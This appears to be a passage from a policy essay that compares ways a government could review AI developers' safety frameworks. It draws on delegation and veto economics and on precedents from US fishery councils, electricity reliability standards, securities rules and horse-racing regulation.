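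If a reviewer plans to learn from the developer's draft and then amend it, the developer can anticipate the amendment and change what it submits. Suppose the right level is 6 and the developer honestly submits the 5 that it wants. A reviewer that knows the developer wants 1 point less than the right level will change the 5 to a 6. Next time, the developer submits a 4, hoping to end up with a 5. The reviewer comes to expect that too, and before long it can learn very little from the draft.

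A developer with a small bias can still convey some information. With a bias of 1 point, the most it can credibly convey is whether the right level is above or below 7. The reviewer then sets the framework at 7.5 or 4.5, and the average squared error is 1.75. That is better than drafting without any information, but worse than leaving the developer alone. With a bias of 2 points, nothing the developer submits is believable, so reading it doesn't help the reviewer.

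Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that someone in charge does better to let a well-informed subordinate decide than to ask the subordinate for information and then decide, as long as the conflict between them is not too large compared with the uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

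A veto can do harm because it also gives the developer a reason to mislead. Suppose that if the reviewer rejects a draft, last year's framework stays in force at level 5. The right level for the new model is 5.5, but the developer wants 4.5 because of its 1-point bias. If it honestly submits 4.5, the reviewer can work out that the right level is 5.5 and will reject the draft, because 5 is closer. The developer may therefore be tempted to submit an even laxer draft to make the model look less dangerous than it is.

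Dessein's comparison with a veto takes the default as fixed. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) lets the person in charge choose it, and the veto then performs much better. With the right default, a veto can do as well as any other arrangement without payments, provided the biases follow a regular enough pattern. They do if the developer always wants somewhat weaker safeguards than the reviewer.

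For a developer with a 1-point bias, the best default is a framework at level 3. The reviewer approves any proposal stricter than 3, knowing that it is 1 point too lax, because the default would be even further from the right level. The reviewer rejects any proposal laxer than 3, and the default applies. The average squared error falls to about 0.78. The default acts as a minimum standard, and the developer can use what it knows to choose a level above it.

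The table gives the average squared error for three developers under each arrangement. Lower is better.

| Developer's bias | Developer decides | Government drafts without the developer's information | Reviewer reads the draft and may amend it | Veto with the best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.78 (default at 3) |
| 2 points | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.22 (default at 4) |
| 3 points | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 (default at 5) |

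As the bias grows, the best default moves towards the government's guess. With a bias of 3 points it reaches 5, which the government would have drafted anyway, so the developer's knowledge goes unused.

This arrangement requires some restraint from the reviewer. A reviewer who receives a 5 can work out that the right answer is 6, and a conscientious one will want to change it to 6. Mylovanov showed that the freedom to make such changes leaves both sides worse off, because the developer stops making honest proposals. A law that bars the reviewer from amending drafts can therefore help the reviewer, because it assures the developer that nobody will use an honest draft against it.

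Legislatures sometimes give up some of their right to amend bills from their own committees. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) explains that this restriction can encourage a committee to gather information, and that the resulting policy can be better for both the committee and the legislature.

Mylovanov points out that a veto also has a practical advantage, because the reviewer has to specify only a default, whereas listing every acceptable decision in advance might take an unmanageable amount of work. For AI, writing one tolerable fallback framework would be much less work than describing every safeguard a developer might reasonably use.

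But the government can choose the best default only if it knows how biased the developer is, and developers don't publish that. Mylovanov warns that even with the right default, the two sides may settle into a different pattern of proposals and rejections from the intended one. A reviewer and a developer may need years of dealing with each other before each can guess how the other will react, and AI frameworks change too fast to give them much practice.

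Squared errors also make a framework that is 2 points too strict exactly as bad as one that is 2 points too lax. Most people would disagree if the danger were a biological weapon. Fear of one kind of mistake can strengthen the case for a veto. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei find that some form of veto is optimal when the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts are and the person in charge is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo. That may describe a developer that always wants to release its model and a regulator that is happy with the models already in use.

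A veto can also stop bad proposals before anyone makes them. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino (2007) finds that a veto works better than delegation, however far apart the two sides are, if it deters enough low-quality proposals. He disputes the view that delegation is usually better. For example, a developer might not bother to submit a quiz on biological weapons to a government that could reject it.

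In all these models, the result depends on how the developer's bias compares with the government's ignorance, and this can differ from one part of a framework to another. A developer wants to keep thieves away from its model weights almost as much as the government does, and it knows its own computers far better, so officials who rewrote the security section would risk making it worse. But a developer racing a competitor has a strong reason to set its stopping point for dangerous capabilities too high, and officials may know as well as the developer does how much danger the public will accept. A law could therefore let the reviewer amend the stopping point but give the reviewer only a veto over the security section, or no power over that section at all.

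### Who does the investigating

In these examples the developer already knows how strict the framework should be. In practice somebody has to work that out, and people put less effort into finding things out if they expect to be overruled. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made this point about bosses and subordinates in 1997.

Suppose a developer's engineers could spend six weeks developing a way to monitor training runs that would save the company ten weeks of work. If the company can be sure of using the new method, the project is worth doing. If there is an even chance that the reviewer will write the old method back into the framework, the expected saving drops to five weeks and the company cancels the project. The reviewer then has no proposal to overrule, so an outsider might conclude that the power to amend was harmless because nobody had used it.

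A veto discourages such work less, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject will approve the new method if it beats the default, even if the reviewer would have preferred something else. A reviewer with the power to amend could write in the preferred alternative, and the engineers would have wasted their six weeks.

More investigation isn't always better, because a developer's engineers might spend six weeks looking for evidence that a tiresome safeguard is unnecessary and stop as soon as they find some. A developer that has to persuade a sceptical reviewer may also prepare its case more carefully than one that can do as it likes. So a reviewer's power to amend a framework could improve the evidence behind it, if the reviewer usually accepts good arguments.

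Advice from a well-informed reviewer may be enough in some cases. Hidir and Migrow study a boss and an agent who both have to gather information before anyone can make a good decision. They find that a boss who is efficient enough can get more effort from the agent by handing over the decision than by keeping control. She can still steer the outcome, because the agent finds her recommendations persuasive.

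This gives some support to OpenAI's plan to let CAISI recommend safeguards but not impose them, though the plan would depend on CAISI doing good research of its own. An understaffed CAISI that repeated what developers already knew couldn't overrule them and would have little chance of persuading them.

### Whether companies keep the rules they wrote

The economic models cover how a framework's strictness is chosen, but not how the company then carries it out. Braithwaite thought companies would be more committed to rules they had written themselves.

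Braithwaite had met executives who seemed to regard safety as the government's problem. A senior manager at a drug company in Australia told him that if the company fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. An American executive said that colleagues who couldn't agree on whether a drug was safe sometimes sent it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and let the agency decide. Braithwaite argued that a company would find it harder to make such excuses about rules it had written.

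But he added that the company will be less committed if the agency vetoes its first version and finally approves one that the company likes less. This weakens the ownership argument for the veto. If the developer with the quiz grudgingly adds specialist testing after three rejections, it may feel little more committed to the words it wrote than if an official had written them. Review reduces the developer's sense of ownership least when its first draft was already good enough.

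One of Braithwaite's two pieces of evidence was Vroom's 1969 review of research on organisations. It found that people tend to accept decisions more readily, and carry them out more efficiently, when they have taken part in making them. But developers would also take part if they gave evidence to a government drafting team, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. The review therefore supports consultation at least as well as it supports letting developers write their own rules.

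Braithwaite's other evidence came from American mines, where a company could ask to replace a general safety standard with its own method, normally one that protected miners at least as well. Officials had granted about 600 of these petitions since 1977. They told him that they rarely had to cite a company for breaking its own version, which they attributed to the companies' commitment to rules they had asked for.

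The officials may have been right, but there are other explanations. These companies had volunteered, and each had asked for a rule that suited it, so the rules were probably easy to follow. Inspectors may also have missed more breaches of rules that each applied to only one mine. Braithwaite gave no figures for how often similar mines broke the general standards. The petitions also had an unusually good default, since a mine that failed to persuade the officials still had to follow the government's rule.

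Some evidence points the other way. Braithwaite discusses an essay in which Thomas Schelling argued that managers can't simply issue instructions and expect staff to obey. Companies struggle to make workers wear safety helmets, for example, and do better when they can say that the government insists. Braithwaite replied that company rules approved by the government would have its backing too. But Schelling's example also shows that the people who write a company's rules may not be the people who have to follow them. An AI developer's policy team may be proud of the framework it wrote, while the engineers who have to delay a training run see it as something another department imposed on them.

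Officials can also damage a company's commitment without changing its rules. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline discovered contaminants in two of its nasal sprays during its own examination. It treated the employee who found them as something of a hero and recalled 1.2 million bottles. The government then issued a press release giving the impression that the FDA had found the problem and forced the recall. Executives told Braithwaite that they felt terribly discouraged. They had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but a regulator that wants companies to look for their own mistakes would be wise to credit them when they find one.

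None of this evidence compares companies that wrote their own rules with similar companies that followed the government's. If factories that must write pollution plans pollute less than factories with no such duty, planning probably helps, but government-written plans might have helped just as much. A better study would take companies with similar hazards, put some under their own rules and others under the government's, and have the same inspectors count breaches of both sets of rules for several years. The researchers would have to assign the groups, because if companies could choose, the most conscientious might all volunteer to write their own rules.

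Braithwaite's qualification suggests another test. Among companies that write their own rules, a researcher could compare those whose first drafts were approved with those that had to revise. If the second group went on to break their rules more often, the rejection might have weakened their commitment. They might also have been more careless from the start, which would explain both the weak first drafts and the breaches. To separate these explanations, the researcher would need reviewers who differed in strictness, so that some companies had to revise drafts that a more lenient reviewer would have approved.

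## US fisheries, where the government may reject a plan but not rewrite it

Since 1976, American sea fisheries have worked under an arrangement much like the one Braithwaite proposed. Regional councils, where fishermen hold many seats, write plans for managing the fish. The Secretary of Commerce can approve a plan or send it back with reasons, but can't change its wording. If a council fails to produce an acceptable plan, the Secretary can write one.

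The Magnuson-Stevens Act governs fishing in US federal waters, which extend to 200 nautical miles from the coast. A fishery plan under the Act is roughly comparable to an AI developer's safety framework. It sets out how to tell when a group of fish stocks is being fished too heavily and what to do about it.

### Who writes the plans

The Act created eight councils. Judge Brasher (2026) explains in *Russo v. Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* that the council for the Gulf of Mexico has 17 voting members. Five are the officials in charge of marine fisheries in the Gulf states. One is a regional director of the National Marine Fisheries Service, the agency that reviews plans on the Secretary's behalf. The Secretary chooses the other 11 from lists that the states' governors submit.

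The U.S. Code's *Regional Fishery Management Councils* requires a governor to nominate at least three people for each vacancy and, where practicable, to consult fishing interests first. Nominees must know about conserving or catching fish, and the Secretary must try to balance commercial and recreational fishermen. Councils decide by majority vote, and a member who disagrees can send the Secretary a written dissent.

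The Fisheries Service has a vote on each council, so it can object to a bad idea while the council is still drafting and can easily change the plan. But the agency also helps write plans that it will later review, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that it only judged what someone else submitted.

Every plan must satisfy ten national standards, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026). The first requires a plan to prevent overfishing while achieving the "optimum yield" from each fishery, and the eighth requires it to take account of the towns that depend on fishing. Closing a fishery for two years might serve the first standard but ruin a town that the eighth is meant to protect. Judge Lynch (2026), in *New England Fishermen's Stewardship Association v. Lutnick*, quotes an earlier ruling that the standards are broadly worded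 and can be in tension, so a reviewer has considerable discretion in applying them.

### The review, step by step

The U.S. Code's *Action by Secretary* requires the Secretary, within five days of receiving a plan or amendment, to start reviewing it and publish a notice inviting comments. The public then has 60 days to respond. Meanwhile, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of State about foreign fishing and the department that runs the Coast Guard about enforcement at sea.

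After the comment period closes, the Secretary has 30 days to approve the plan, reject it or approve part of it. A council should therefore have its answer in about 95 days. If the Secretary rejects any part of the plan, he or she must notify the council which law that part conflicts with, explain the conflict and recommend how to fix it. The council may then submit a revised version, which goes through the same review. Lynch points out that the Act doesn't limit how many times the Secretary can send a plan back.

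Partial approval falls between a veto and a power to amend, since the Secretary can strike out a bad provision but can't write a better one. It would work well for OpenAI's rivals clause, because a reviewer could reject that clause and approve the rest of the framework. It would help much less with the multiple-choice quiz on biological weapons, because striking out the quiz would leave the framework with no test for them. Partial approval can also undo a compromise. If a council pairs a higher catch limit with the closure of a spawning ground, and the Secretary approves only the higher limit, the result may be worse than either the old plan or the council's full proposal.

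If the Secretary does not respond within the 30 days, the plan takes effect as if approved. This prevents the agency from blocking a council's plan by not deciding, but it can also let a plan through unreviewed when the agency is overworked. In *Arnesen v. Lutnick*, Judge Higginson (2026) accepted that a Secretary who misses the deadline may lose the chance to reject the plan. But the rule has less force in fisheries than it seems to, because a plan doesn't bind any fisherman until the Secretary issues regulations to carry it out, and nobody else can issue those. An AI safety framework needs no such second step, so if a law treated silence as approval, an understaffed office could approve a framework by failing to read it in time.

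Although the Secretary can only veto a plan, he or she can amend the regulations that fishermen must obey. A council normally submits draft regulations with its plan, and the Secretary has 15 days to check that they fit the plan and the law. If they don't, the Secretary returns them to the council with recommendations. If they do, the Secretary publishes them for comment and may revise them before making them final, but must consult the council and explain the changes publicly.

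### When the Secretary writes the plan

The Act provides for the Secretary to draft plans as a backstop in two main situations. In the first, the Secretary *may* write a plan if a council takes unreasonably long to produce one that a fishery needs, or if the Secretary rejects a plan and the council doesn't submit a revision.

In the second, the Secretary *must* write one. When the Secretary finds that a stock is overfished, meaning too few fish are left, the council has two years to prepare and implement measures that end overfishing immediately and let the stock recover. The stock must recover as quickly as possible, and within ten years unless the biology of the fish, other environmental conditions or an international agreement requires longer. If the council hasn't submitted anything after two years, the Secretary has nine months to write the plan.

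The threat that the Secretary will write a plan is more believable when the law requires it than when the law only allows it. A Secretary who is only allowed to write one can always find reasons to give the council more time, and the council will know it. When the Act sets a deadline, environmental groups can sue a Secretary who misses it.

The Secretary has to hold public hearings in the area concerned, send the draft to the council for comment, and give the public 60 days to respond. The council can't insist on any changes. But on a literal reading, the Secretary can't use the first power while a council keeps responding to rejections, because it depends on the council failing to submit a revision. A council could perhaps delay a government plan for some time by resubmitting its own with small changes. The Act also bars the Secretary from including a limit on who may fish unless the council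 agrees, a restriction that several courts have now found unconstitutional.

The old rules usually apply until a new plan is ready, which benefits anyone who wants to keep fishing a shrinking stock at the old rate. The two-year deadline and the nine months for government drafting add up to 33 months, which is a long time for a stock in decline.

The Act deals with this by allowing temporary rules. In 2022 the Secretary told the Gulf council that gag grouper, a reef fish, was being overfished. The council asked for temporary catch limits while it worked on a permanent amendment. The Secretary put them in force in May 2023 and extended them that October. The permanent rule followed in May 2024 and cut annual catch limits by about 86%. Temporary rules that change an existing plan can last only about a year, so a council can't use them to put off a permanent amendment for long.

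An AI regulator could use the same tool. If it rejected a developer's new framework because the quiz was inadequate, it could order two weeks of specialist testing for any model released while the developer wrote a better one. The regulator could then avoid both leaving the old framework in force unchanged and banning the developer from operating.

### New England cod in 2023

A dispute over cod shows how a reviewer can get changes without formally rejecting anything. The New England council had prepared Framework Adjustment 65, a package of catch limits and other measures for cod and similar fish. A "framework adjustment" is a faster way to change measures under an existing plan. Lynch gives the dates.

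| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Fisheries Service tells the council that Gulf of Maine cod is recovering too slowly and asks for revisions by August 2023 |
| 22 February 2023 | The council submits a preliminary version |
| 5 April | The Fisheries Service sends a letter setting out its concerns |
| 18 April | The council submits a revised version |
| 17 May | The director of the Fisheries Service approves the proposed rule for publication |
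| 31 May | The Fisheries Service publishes it for comment |
| 18 August | The Fisheries Service publishes the final rule |

The agency's concerns included how much cod the council proposed to let people catch in 2023 and 2024 on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. The council answered in 13 days with a new version that made every change the agency had requested and gave the reasoning and the analysis of effects behind the cod figures. The agency then proposed all the measures "as recommended" by the council.

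The agency influenced the text by letter before the formal review began, although the published documents alone might suggest that the council wrote the rule and the government simply agreed. This is one way a veto with reasons can turn into drafting. The dates fit two explanations. The council may have welcomed the letter as good advice, or it may have given in because the August deadline was close and a formal refusal would have meant months of delay.

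The agency's regional administrator, who recommended that the agency approve the rule, also sat on the council and would have known from its meetings which changes the council was likely to accept. A government official who reviewed OpenAI's framework would have no seat on the company's Safety Advisory Group.

### What happened to the fish

The early record was poor. By the 1990s many American stocks were being fished too heavily, and some collapsed, according to Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026). Commercial fishing revenue fell from $9.3 billion in 1988 to $5.3 billion in 2002, in 2024 dollars. Ocean Conservancy is an environmental group that campaigns for stricter limits, and revenue depends on prices as well as catches, but neither easily accounts for a 43% fall.

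Congress rewrote much of the Act in 1996 and again in 2006, adding deadlines for rebuilding overfished stocks and requiring annual catch limits based on scientific advice.

The figures have since improved. At the end of 2023, NOAA Fisheries (the National Marine Fisheries Service) counted 50 stocks that had recovered since 2000 and 47 that were overfished. It also found that 94% of stocks were not subject to overfishing, the highest share it had recorded. (A stock can be overfished because of what people caught 20 years ago, even if nobody is taking too much of it now.) The agency's *Status of Stocks 2024* reports one more recovery and far fewer overfished stocks, although slightly more stocks were subject to overfishing. According to Ocean Conservancy, 52 stocks had recovered and 42 were overfished by 2025.

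The number of rebuilt stocks is a running total, so it can keep rising even if the stocks still in trouble are not recovering. Ocean Conservancy cites an analysis by government scientists in which 65% of the stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling population estimates. The Secretary had approved or written the plans for these stocks. Greater amberjack in the Gulf has reportedly been overfished and under a rebuilding plan since 2003. A 2020 assessment confirmed that it was still overfished, and in 2023 the government cut the commercial catch limit by about 80%.

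Fishery plans at least have results that outsiders can check. The Secretary must report to Congress every year on which stocks are overfished, so a critic can compare a plan's promises with the number of fish. But at the end of October 2025, Ocean Conservancy complained in *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) that the 2024 report, which would normally have come out that spring, had still not appeared. Nobody can count the biological attacks an AI safety framework has prevented, and several years without a disaster could reflect either a good framework or good luck.

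### Whether review or stricter standards helped

The Secretary could already reject plans while the stocks were collapsing, and the improvement came after Congress tightened the standards. That timing suggests that the power to reject does little unless the reviewer has definite standards to apply. Before Congress set a deadline for rebuilding, a council could call a slow recovery "optimum" for its fishing towns, and a Secretary who disagreed would have had to argue over the meaning of broad phrases. Under a ten-year deadline, a plan that takes 15 years without a permitted excuse is plainly unlawful.

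The gag grouper and amberjack amendments support this view. In both cases the government notified the council that a stock was overfished, and the statutory notice and deadline prompted the council to propose a very large cut. The Secretary adopted the council's regulation unchanged.

But review could have mattered even though nobody had to change the rule. The Gulf council presumably knew that the Secretary would refuse a weak plan and could then write a stricter one, and it may have proposed the 86% cut partly for that reason. The agency also has a seat on the council, so some of its influence would not appear as corrections. And if Congress had passed the 1996 and 2006 amendments without giving anyone the power to reject plans, councils that disliked the deadlines might have found ways around them.

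Congress also tightened the rules for the Secretary, who reviews the plans. The Secretary must identify overfished stocks, notify councils, check at least every two years whether rebuilding plans are working, and write a plan when a council doesn't. This makes it harder for a negligent Secretary to approve weak plans and ignore the results.

Over the same decades, some fisheries also limited the number of boats, and changes in the sea can help or hurt a stock whatever the plan says. To separate the effect of the standards from that of agency review, a researcher could compare the catch limits that councils first proposed with those in the final rules, before and after each amendment. If councils began proposing lower limits straight after Congress acted, the standards probably had the larger effect, whereas review mattered more if proposals stayed high and the agency kept sending them back.

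The fisheries history suggests that approving AI safety frameworks against vague criteria is risky. A reviewer who can reject a framework only for failing to keep risk "acceptable" is in roughly the same position as a Secretary who must protect a fish stock under an "optimum" standard. Congress could give an AI reviewer a firmer criterion, such as a fixed stopping point. But even firm deadlines can be missed for many years if the measures in an approved plan are too weak, as happened with amberjack.

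### Fishermen who vote on their own catch

A fisherman on a council who votes for a higher catch limit may earn more this year, while the harm comes later and falls mostly on others who fish the same stock. Council members have some reason to restrain one another when dividing the catch, since a commercial fisherman won't want charter boats to take more than their share. But they may easily agree to raise the total, since all of them could then catch more.

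The Act allows this conflict of interest but includes rules meant to limit it. Nominees must disclose their finances before the Secretary can appoint them. The Secretary can remove an appointed member who breaks the conflict-of-interest rules or whom two-thirds of the council wants removed. Nobody can serve more than three consecutive three-year terms.

The more important protection is probably that scientists limit how many fish the councils may let people catch. Each council has a scientific and statistical committee made up of government employees, academics and independent experts. The Congressional Research Service explains that a council's annual catch limits may not exceed the fishing level recommended by this committee or a separate peer review. Within that level, the fishermen can still argue about seasons, nets and who gets what.

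The council appoints the committee's members, so it could try to choose scientists who tend to be optimistic about fish stocks. Members must have strong credentials and disclose their interests, and if the council picked poor ones, the government could reject its plan for ignoring the best scientific information. These safeguards are still weaker than having someone else choose the members.

Independent experts could similarly set the stopping point in an AI framework, while the developer chooses its own tests and monitoring. But fishery scientists have an easier job, because they can survey a population and estimate how much fishing it can sustain, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

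### The case for letting fishermen write the plans

Supporters of the councils argue that the people who use a fishery know things that officials in Washington don't, and are more likely to accept rules they helped make. Higginson calls the Act a "highly successful" tool of cooperation between federal and state governments and stresses that it brings in state, local and industry views. He was explaining why Congress would still want the councils if they lost some of their powers, so his praise isn't a finding about whether fishermen's involvement improved fish stocks.

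Some fishing businesses agree with him. Two industry groups, the Gulf of Mexico Reef Fish Shareholders' Alliance and Seafood Harvesters of America, took the government's side in *Arnesen*. They warned that undoing the councils' work would create uncertainty about whether anyone would conserve the fisheries. Their businesses depend on those fisheries, so they had good reason to want limits on fishing, including their own.

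The fishermen who sued in that case had not consented to the amberjack limits. Dominick and James Russo, who had fished the Gulf for about 30 years and counted gag grouper as their most profitable catch, had not consented to the new limits on it either. They argued that they would exceed those limits if the law let them. The Gulf council had voted 14 to 1 for the gag grouper amendment, but a vote by fishermen's representatives doesn't mean that every fisherman who has to stay in port agreed.

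Commitment matters in fisheries because a council relies on thousands of boat captains to carry out its plan, and most of them never sat on the council. An AI company can order its engineers to comply with a framework they may not have written, but a council has no such authority over captains.

The Act offers a way to test the argument about consent. The Secretary, not a council, writes the plans for tunas and other Atlantic fish that migrate through several councils' waters. A researcher could check whether fishermen break those rules more often than the ones the councils drafted. Any difference might have other causes, because fish that cross oceans also come under international agreements and are harder to manage.

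### Whether councils can block the Secretary

The Act also gave each council, which drafted the plans, three vetoes over the Secretary, who reviewed them. The Secretary needed approval from a majority of the council to limit who may fish in a fishery, and from three-quarters of the council to repeal a plan or hand management of a fishery to a state.

In 2022 the Mid-Atlantic council approved lower commercial catch limits for summer flounder, scup and black sea bass. Two fishermen, Raymond Lofstad and Gus Lovgren, sued. They argued that council members held so much power that the Constitution required the President or the head of a department to appoint them. In *Lofstad v. Raimondo*, Judge Bibas (2024) wrote for a divided panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the fishermen were right about the council's three vetoes. Nobody could override the vetoes, so an unelected council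 could stop a Secretary who answers to the President. The court amended its opinion the next day, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine (2024) noted that the change did not affect the judgment.

The government had told the court that councils rarely used the vetoes. Bibas replied that a veto can deter people from making proposals. Economists make the same point about agenda-setters and reviewers, and it applies equally to the Secretary's power to reject plans.

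Judge Rendell dissented. She doubted that the councils' powers were significant enough to raise the problem, since only the Secretary can issue binding regulations.

The court agreed with the fishermen and removed the councils' vetoes, leaving the councils as advisers. But it kept the catch limits the fishermen wanted removed, because the council hadn't used a veto to produce them. In February 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

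Other courts have mostly followed. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result in a case over amberjack in March 2026. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit challenges unaccountable, unconstitutional rulemaking* records that the fishermen's lawyers asked the full court in May to rehear the case. In April the First Circuit refused to undo the New England cod rule. According to Brasher, it held that fishermen can't rely on vetoes that played no part in the rule they are challenging. His own court, the Eleventh Circuit, disagreed on that point in September. It let the Russos bring their case and held the vetoes unconstitutional, but left the gag grouper limits in place.

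These rulings make the Secretary's review broader than the Act's wording suggests. The Secretary must check a plan against the law and, when rejecting it, name the law it breaks. The fishermen argued that the Secretary therefore had to accept any lawful plan, however unwise. The Third, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits disagreed, holding that nothing in the Act stops the Secretary from rejecting a plan on other grounds, partly because councils would have too much power if they could force lawful plans on the Secretary. It's unclear what the Secretary should write in the rejection notice if the plan breaks no law, though the national standards are broad enough that the Secretary could usually find one to cite.

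The rulings also make it fairly clear that the Secretary is responsible for a catch limit, even if a council wrote every word of it. The Secretary issues the limit as a regulation, and fishermen who want to overturn it have to challenge that regulation. In *Arnesen* the court held that it had no jurisdiction over the council's amendment itself. Responsibility for an approved AI framework would be less clear. If Congress wanted the government to take responsibility for a framework, it could copy the fishery system and have the regulator issue the important parts as its own rules.

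A law that let an industry council block an AI regulator would probably raise the same constitutional objection. Private bodies that write rules for electricity, securities and horse racing have faced related challenges. Developers could still propose frameworks for a regulator to adopt, as long as the regulator had the final decision.

### A council and a company

A fishery council is a public body on which rivals and officials vote in the open, and its minutes record each member's vote whenever someone asks for a roll call. A proposal that would enrich one fishing company needs votes from members who fish for somebody else. An AI developer writing its own framework has no such opponents, because its board and its Safety Advisory Group all work for the same company. The closer equivalent in AI would be a council of several developers, officials and outside scientists writing a standard for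 all the developers. That would be more like the drafting of the European code than like OpenAI writing its *Preparedness Framework*.

Fishermen also suffer more from their own mistakes than AI developers would. If a council allows too much fishing, its members' catches fall within a few years, yet many members still approved plans that let stocks collapse. A developer whose model helped someone spread a disease would face lawsuits and disgrace, but most of the victims would be strangers. Self-interest wasn't enough to make councils protect cod, so it seems unlikely to be enough to make developers protect the public.

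The fishery timetable would be hard to use for AI. A council has two years to respond when a stock is overfished. OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model less than four weeks after announcing that it couldn't rule out that level of capability. Even the ordinary 95-day review would have ended long after the company decided to release the model. An AI reviewer would need to work much faster, or approve the framework before the developer has a model that tests it.

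## Private rule-makers in electricity, securities and horse racing

Fishery councils are public bodies, but Congress has also let private organisations write binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the power grid. Stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) write rules for brokers, and the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority writes rules for thoroughbred racing. A federal agency reviews each organisation's rules, but only some of these agencies may change them.

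| | Electricity | Securities | Horse racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing agency | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Test for approving a rule | Just, reasonable and in the public interest | Consistent with the securities law | Consistent with the racing law and with rules the FTC has approved |
| Can the agency rewrite a rule? | No, but it can order NERC to write one on a given subject | Yes | Yes, since the end of 2022 |

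Like the fishery councils, these organisations write rules for whole industries, not only for themselves. They are still useful to compare, because the government agencies that review their rules have similar jobs but different powers over the text.

### Three versions of a cold-weather standard

Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, FERC must return to NERC any standard it disapproves. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. FERC can therefore name the problem and set a deadline, but NERC writes the standard. A NERC standard normally needs two-thirds of a weighted industry vote, and the voters include companies that must obey it.

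In February 2021 freezing weather shut down power stations across Texas and neighbouring states. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC staff found that 1,045 generating units had failed or cut their output, most often because equipment froze. Investigators had recommended better winter preparation after a similar storm in 2011, but NERC responded with a voluntary guideline.

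This time NERC wrote a mandatory standard, EOP-012, which took three versions. It requires owners to protect their plants against the extreme cold that local weather records show is possible.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Blackouts in Texas | |
| October 2022 | NERC submits the first version | 20 |
| February 2023 | FERC approves it and orders changes within 12 months | 4 |
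| February 2024 | NERC submits the second version | 12 |
| June 2024 | FERC approves it and orders more changes within nine months | 4 |
| April 2025 | NERC submits the third version | 10 |
| September 2025 | FERC approves it | 5 |

The whole process took 55 months, and the standard was with NERC for 42 of them.

Much of the delay came from disagreement over an exemption. The first version excused a plant owner from adding freeze protection if the owner declared that a technical, commercial or operational constraint prevented it. FERC worried that owners could exempt themselves whenever protection was expensive, and asked for criteria an auditor could check. NERC's second version defined the constraints more narrowly. FERC still found the definition too vague, and told NERC to make it objective and review the owners' declarations.

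An AI developer might similarly promise two weeks of specialist testing for biological weapons "unless commercial constraints prevent it". A reviewer with the power to amend could delete the exception. FERC instead had to explain its objection twice, and 31 months passed between its first approval and its last. Writing the standard itself might not have saved FERC all of that time, since it would still have had to consult the industry. It might also have banned an excuse that some old plants need.

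FERC avoided leaving plant owners without a rule by approving each imperfect version and ordering a better one. The second version took effect in October 2024, and plant owners had to follow it while NERC fixed it. An AI regulator could likewise approve, for now, the framework of the developer that tests its models with a multiple-choice quiz, and order a serious test within 60 days. The deadline would need a penalty, because the developer would have less reason to hurry than if it had to stop operating.

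The quality of the final standard is harder to judge. A fair test would compare how often plants fail at the same temperature before and after the standard took effect, and would separate failures caused by frozen equipment from those caused by gas shortages, which EOP-012 can't prevent.

### The SEC's rarely used power to rewrite

An exchange or FINRA must submit most new rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Under section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC must approve a rule if it is consistent with the Act and disapprove it otherwise. The SEC has up to 240 days after publication to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved.

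A separate part of section 19 lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of these bodies when it thinks this is necessary or appropriate. The SEC therefore doesn't have to wait for an exchange to propose a change.

The SEC appears to have used this power to adopt only four rules, all between 1975 and 1989, although exchanges and FINRA now submit well over a thousand proposals a year. Two of the rules barred exchanges from preventing their members from trading elsewhere. Another let several exchanges list the same stock options.

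The remaining rule, from 1988, barred exchanges from listing companies that took voting power away from their existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1990, holding that Congress had not given the SEC the power to regulate corporate governance in this way. The SEC's chairman later urged the main exchanges to adopt a similar policy themselves, and in 1994 they did, which gave the SEC most of what it had tried to impose by rewriting the rules.

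A rarely used power can still deter people, as Judge Bibas said of the fishery councils' vetoes. In the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), a case about horse racing, Chief Judge Sutton thought the private rule-maker was unlikely to overlook the threat of modification. But the SEC has other ways to pressure an exchange, including refusing its next proposal. To find out how much the power to rewrite adds, a researcher would need the drafts and staff comments from before each formal submission.

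### A dispute over horseshoes

Before 2020, 38 states had their own systems for regulating horse racing. Congress replaced much of this for thoroughbreds with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act. The Act relies on a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Authority, to write national rules on drugs and racetrack safety. Five of its nine board members come from outside the industry and four from within it.

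Congress modelled the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act on the securities system but left out the regulator's power to rewrite rules. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the Act and with rules it had already approved. It had 60 days after publishing a proposal to decide.

When the Horseracing Authority proposed restricting the kinds of horseshoes allowed in races, some people objected. Judge Duncan (2026) recalls in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. In its review, the FTC could consider whether the Act allowed a rule about horseshoes, but not whether the rule was sensible.

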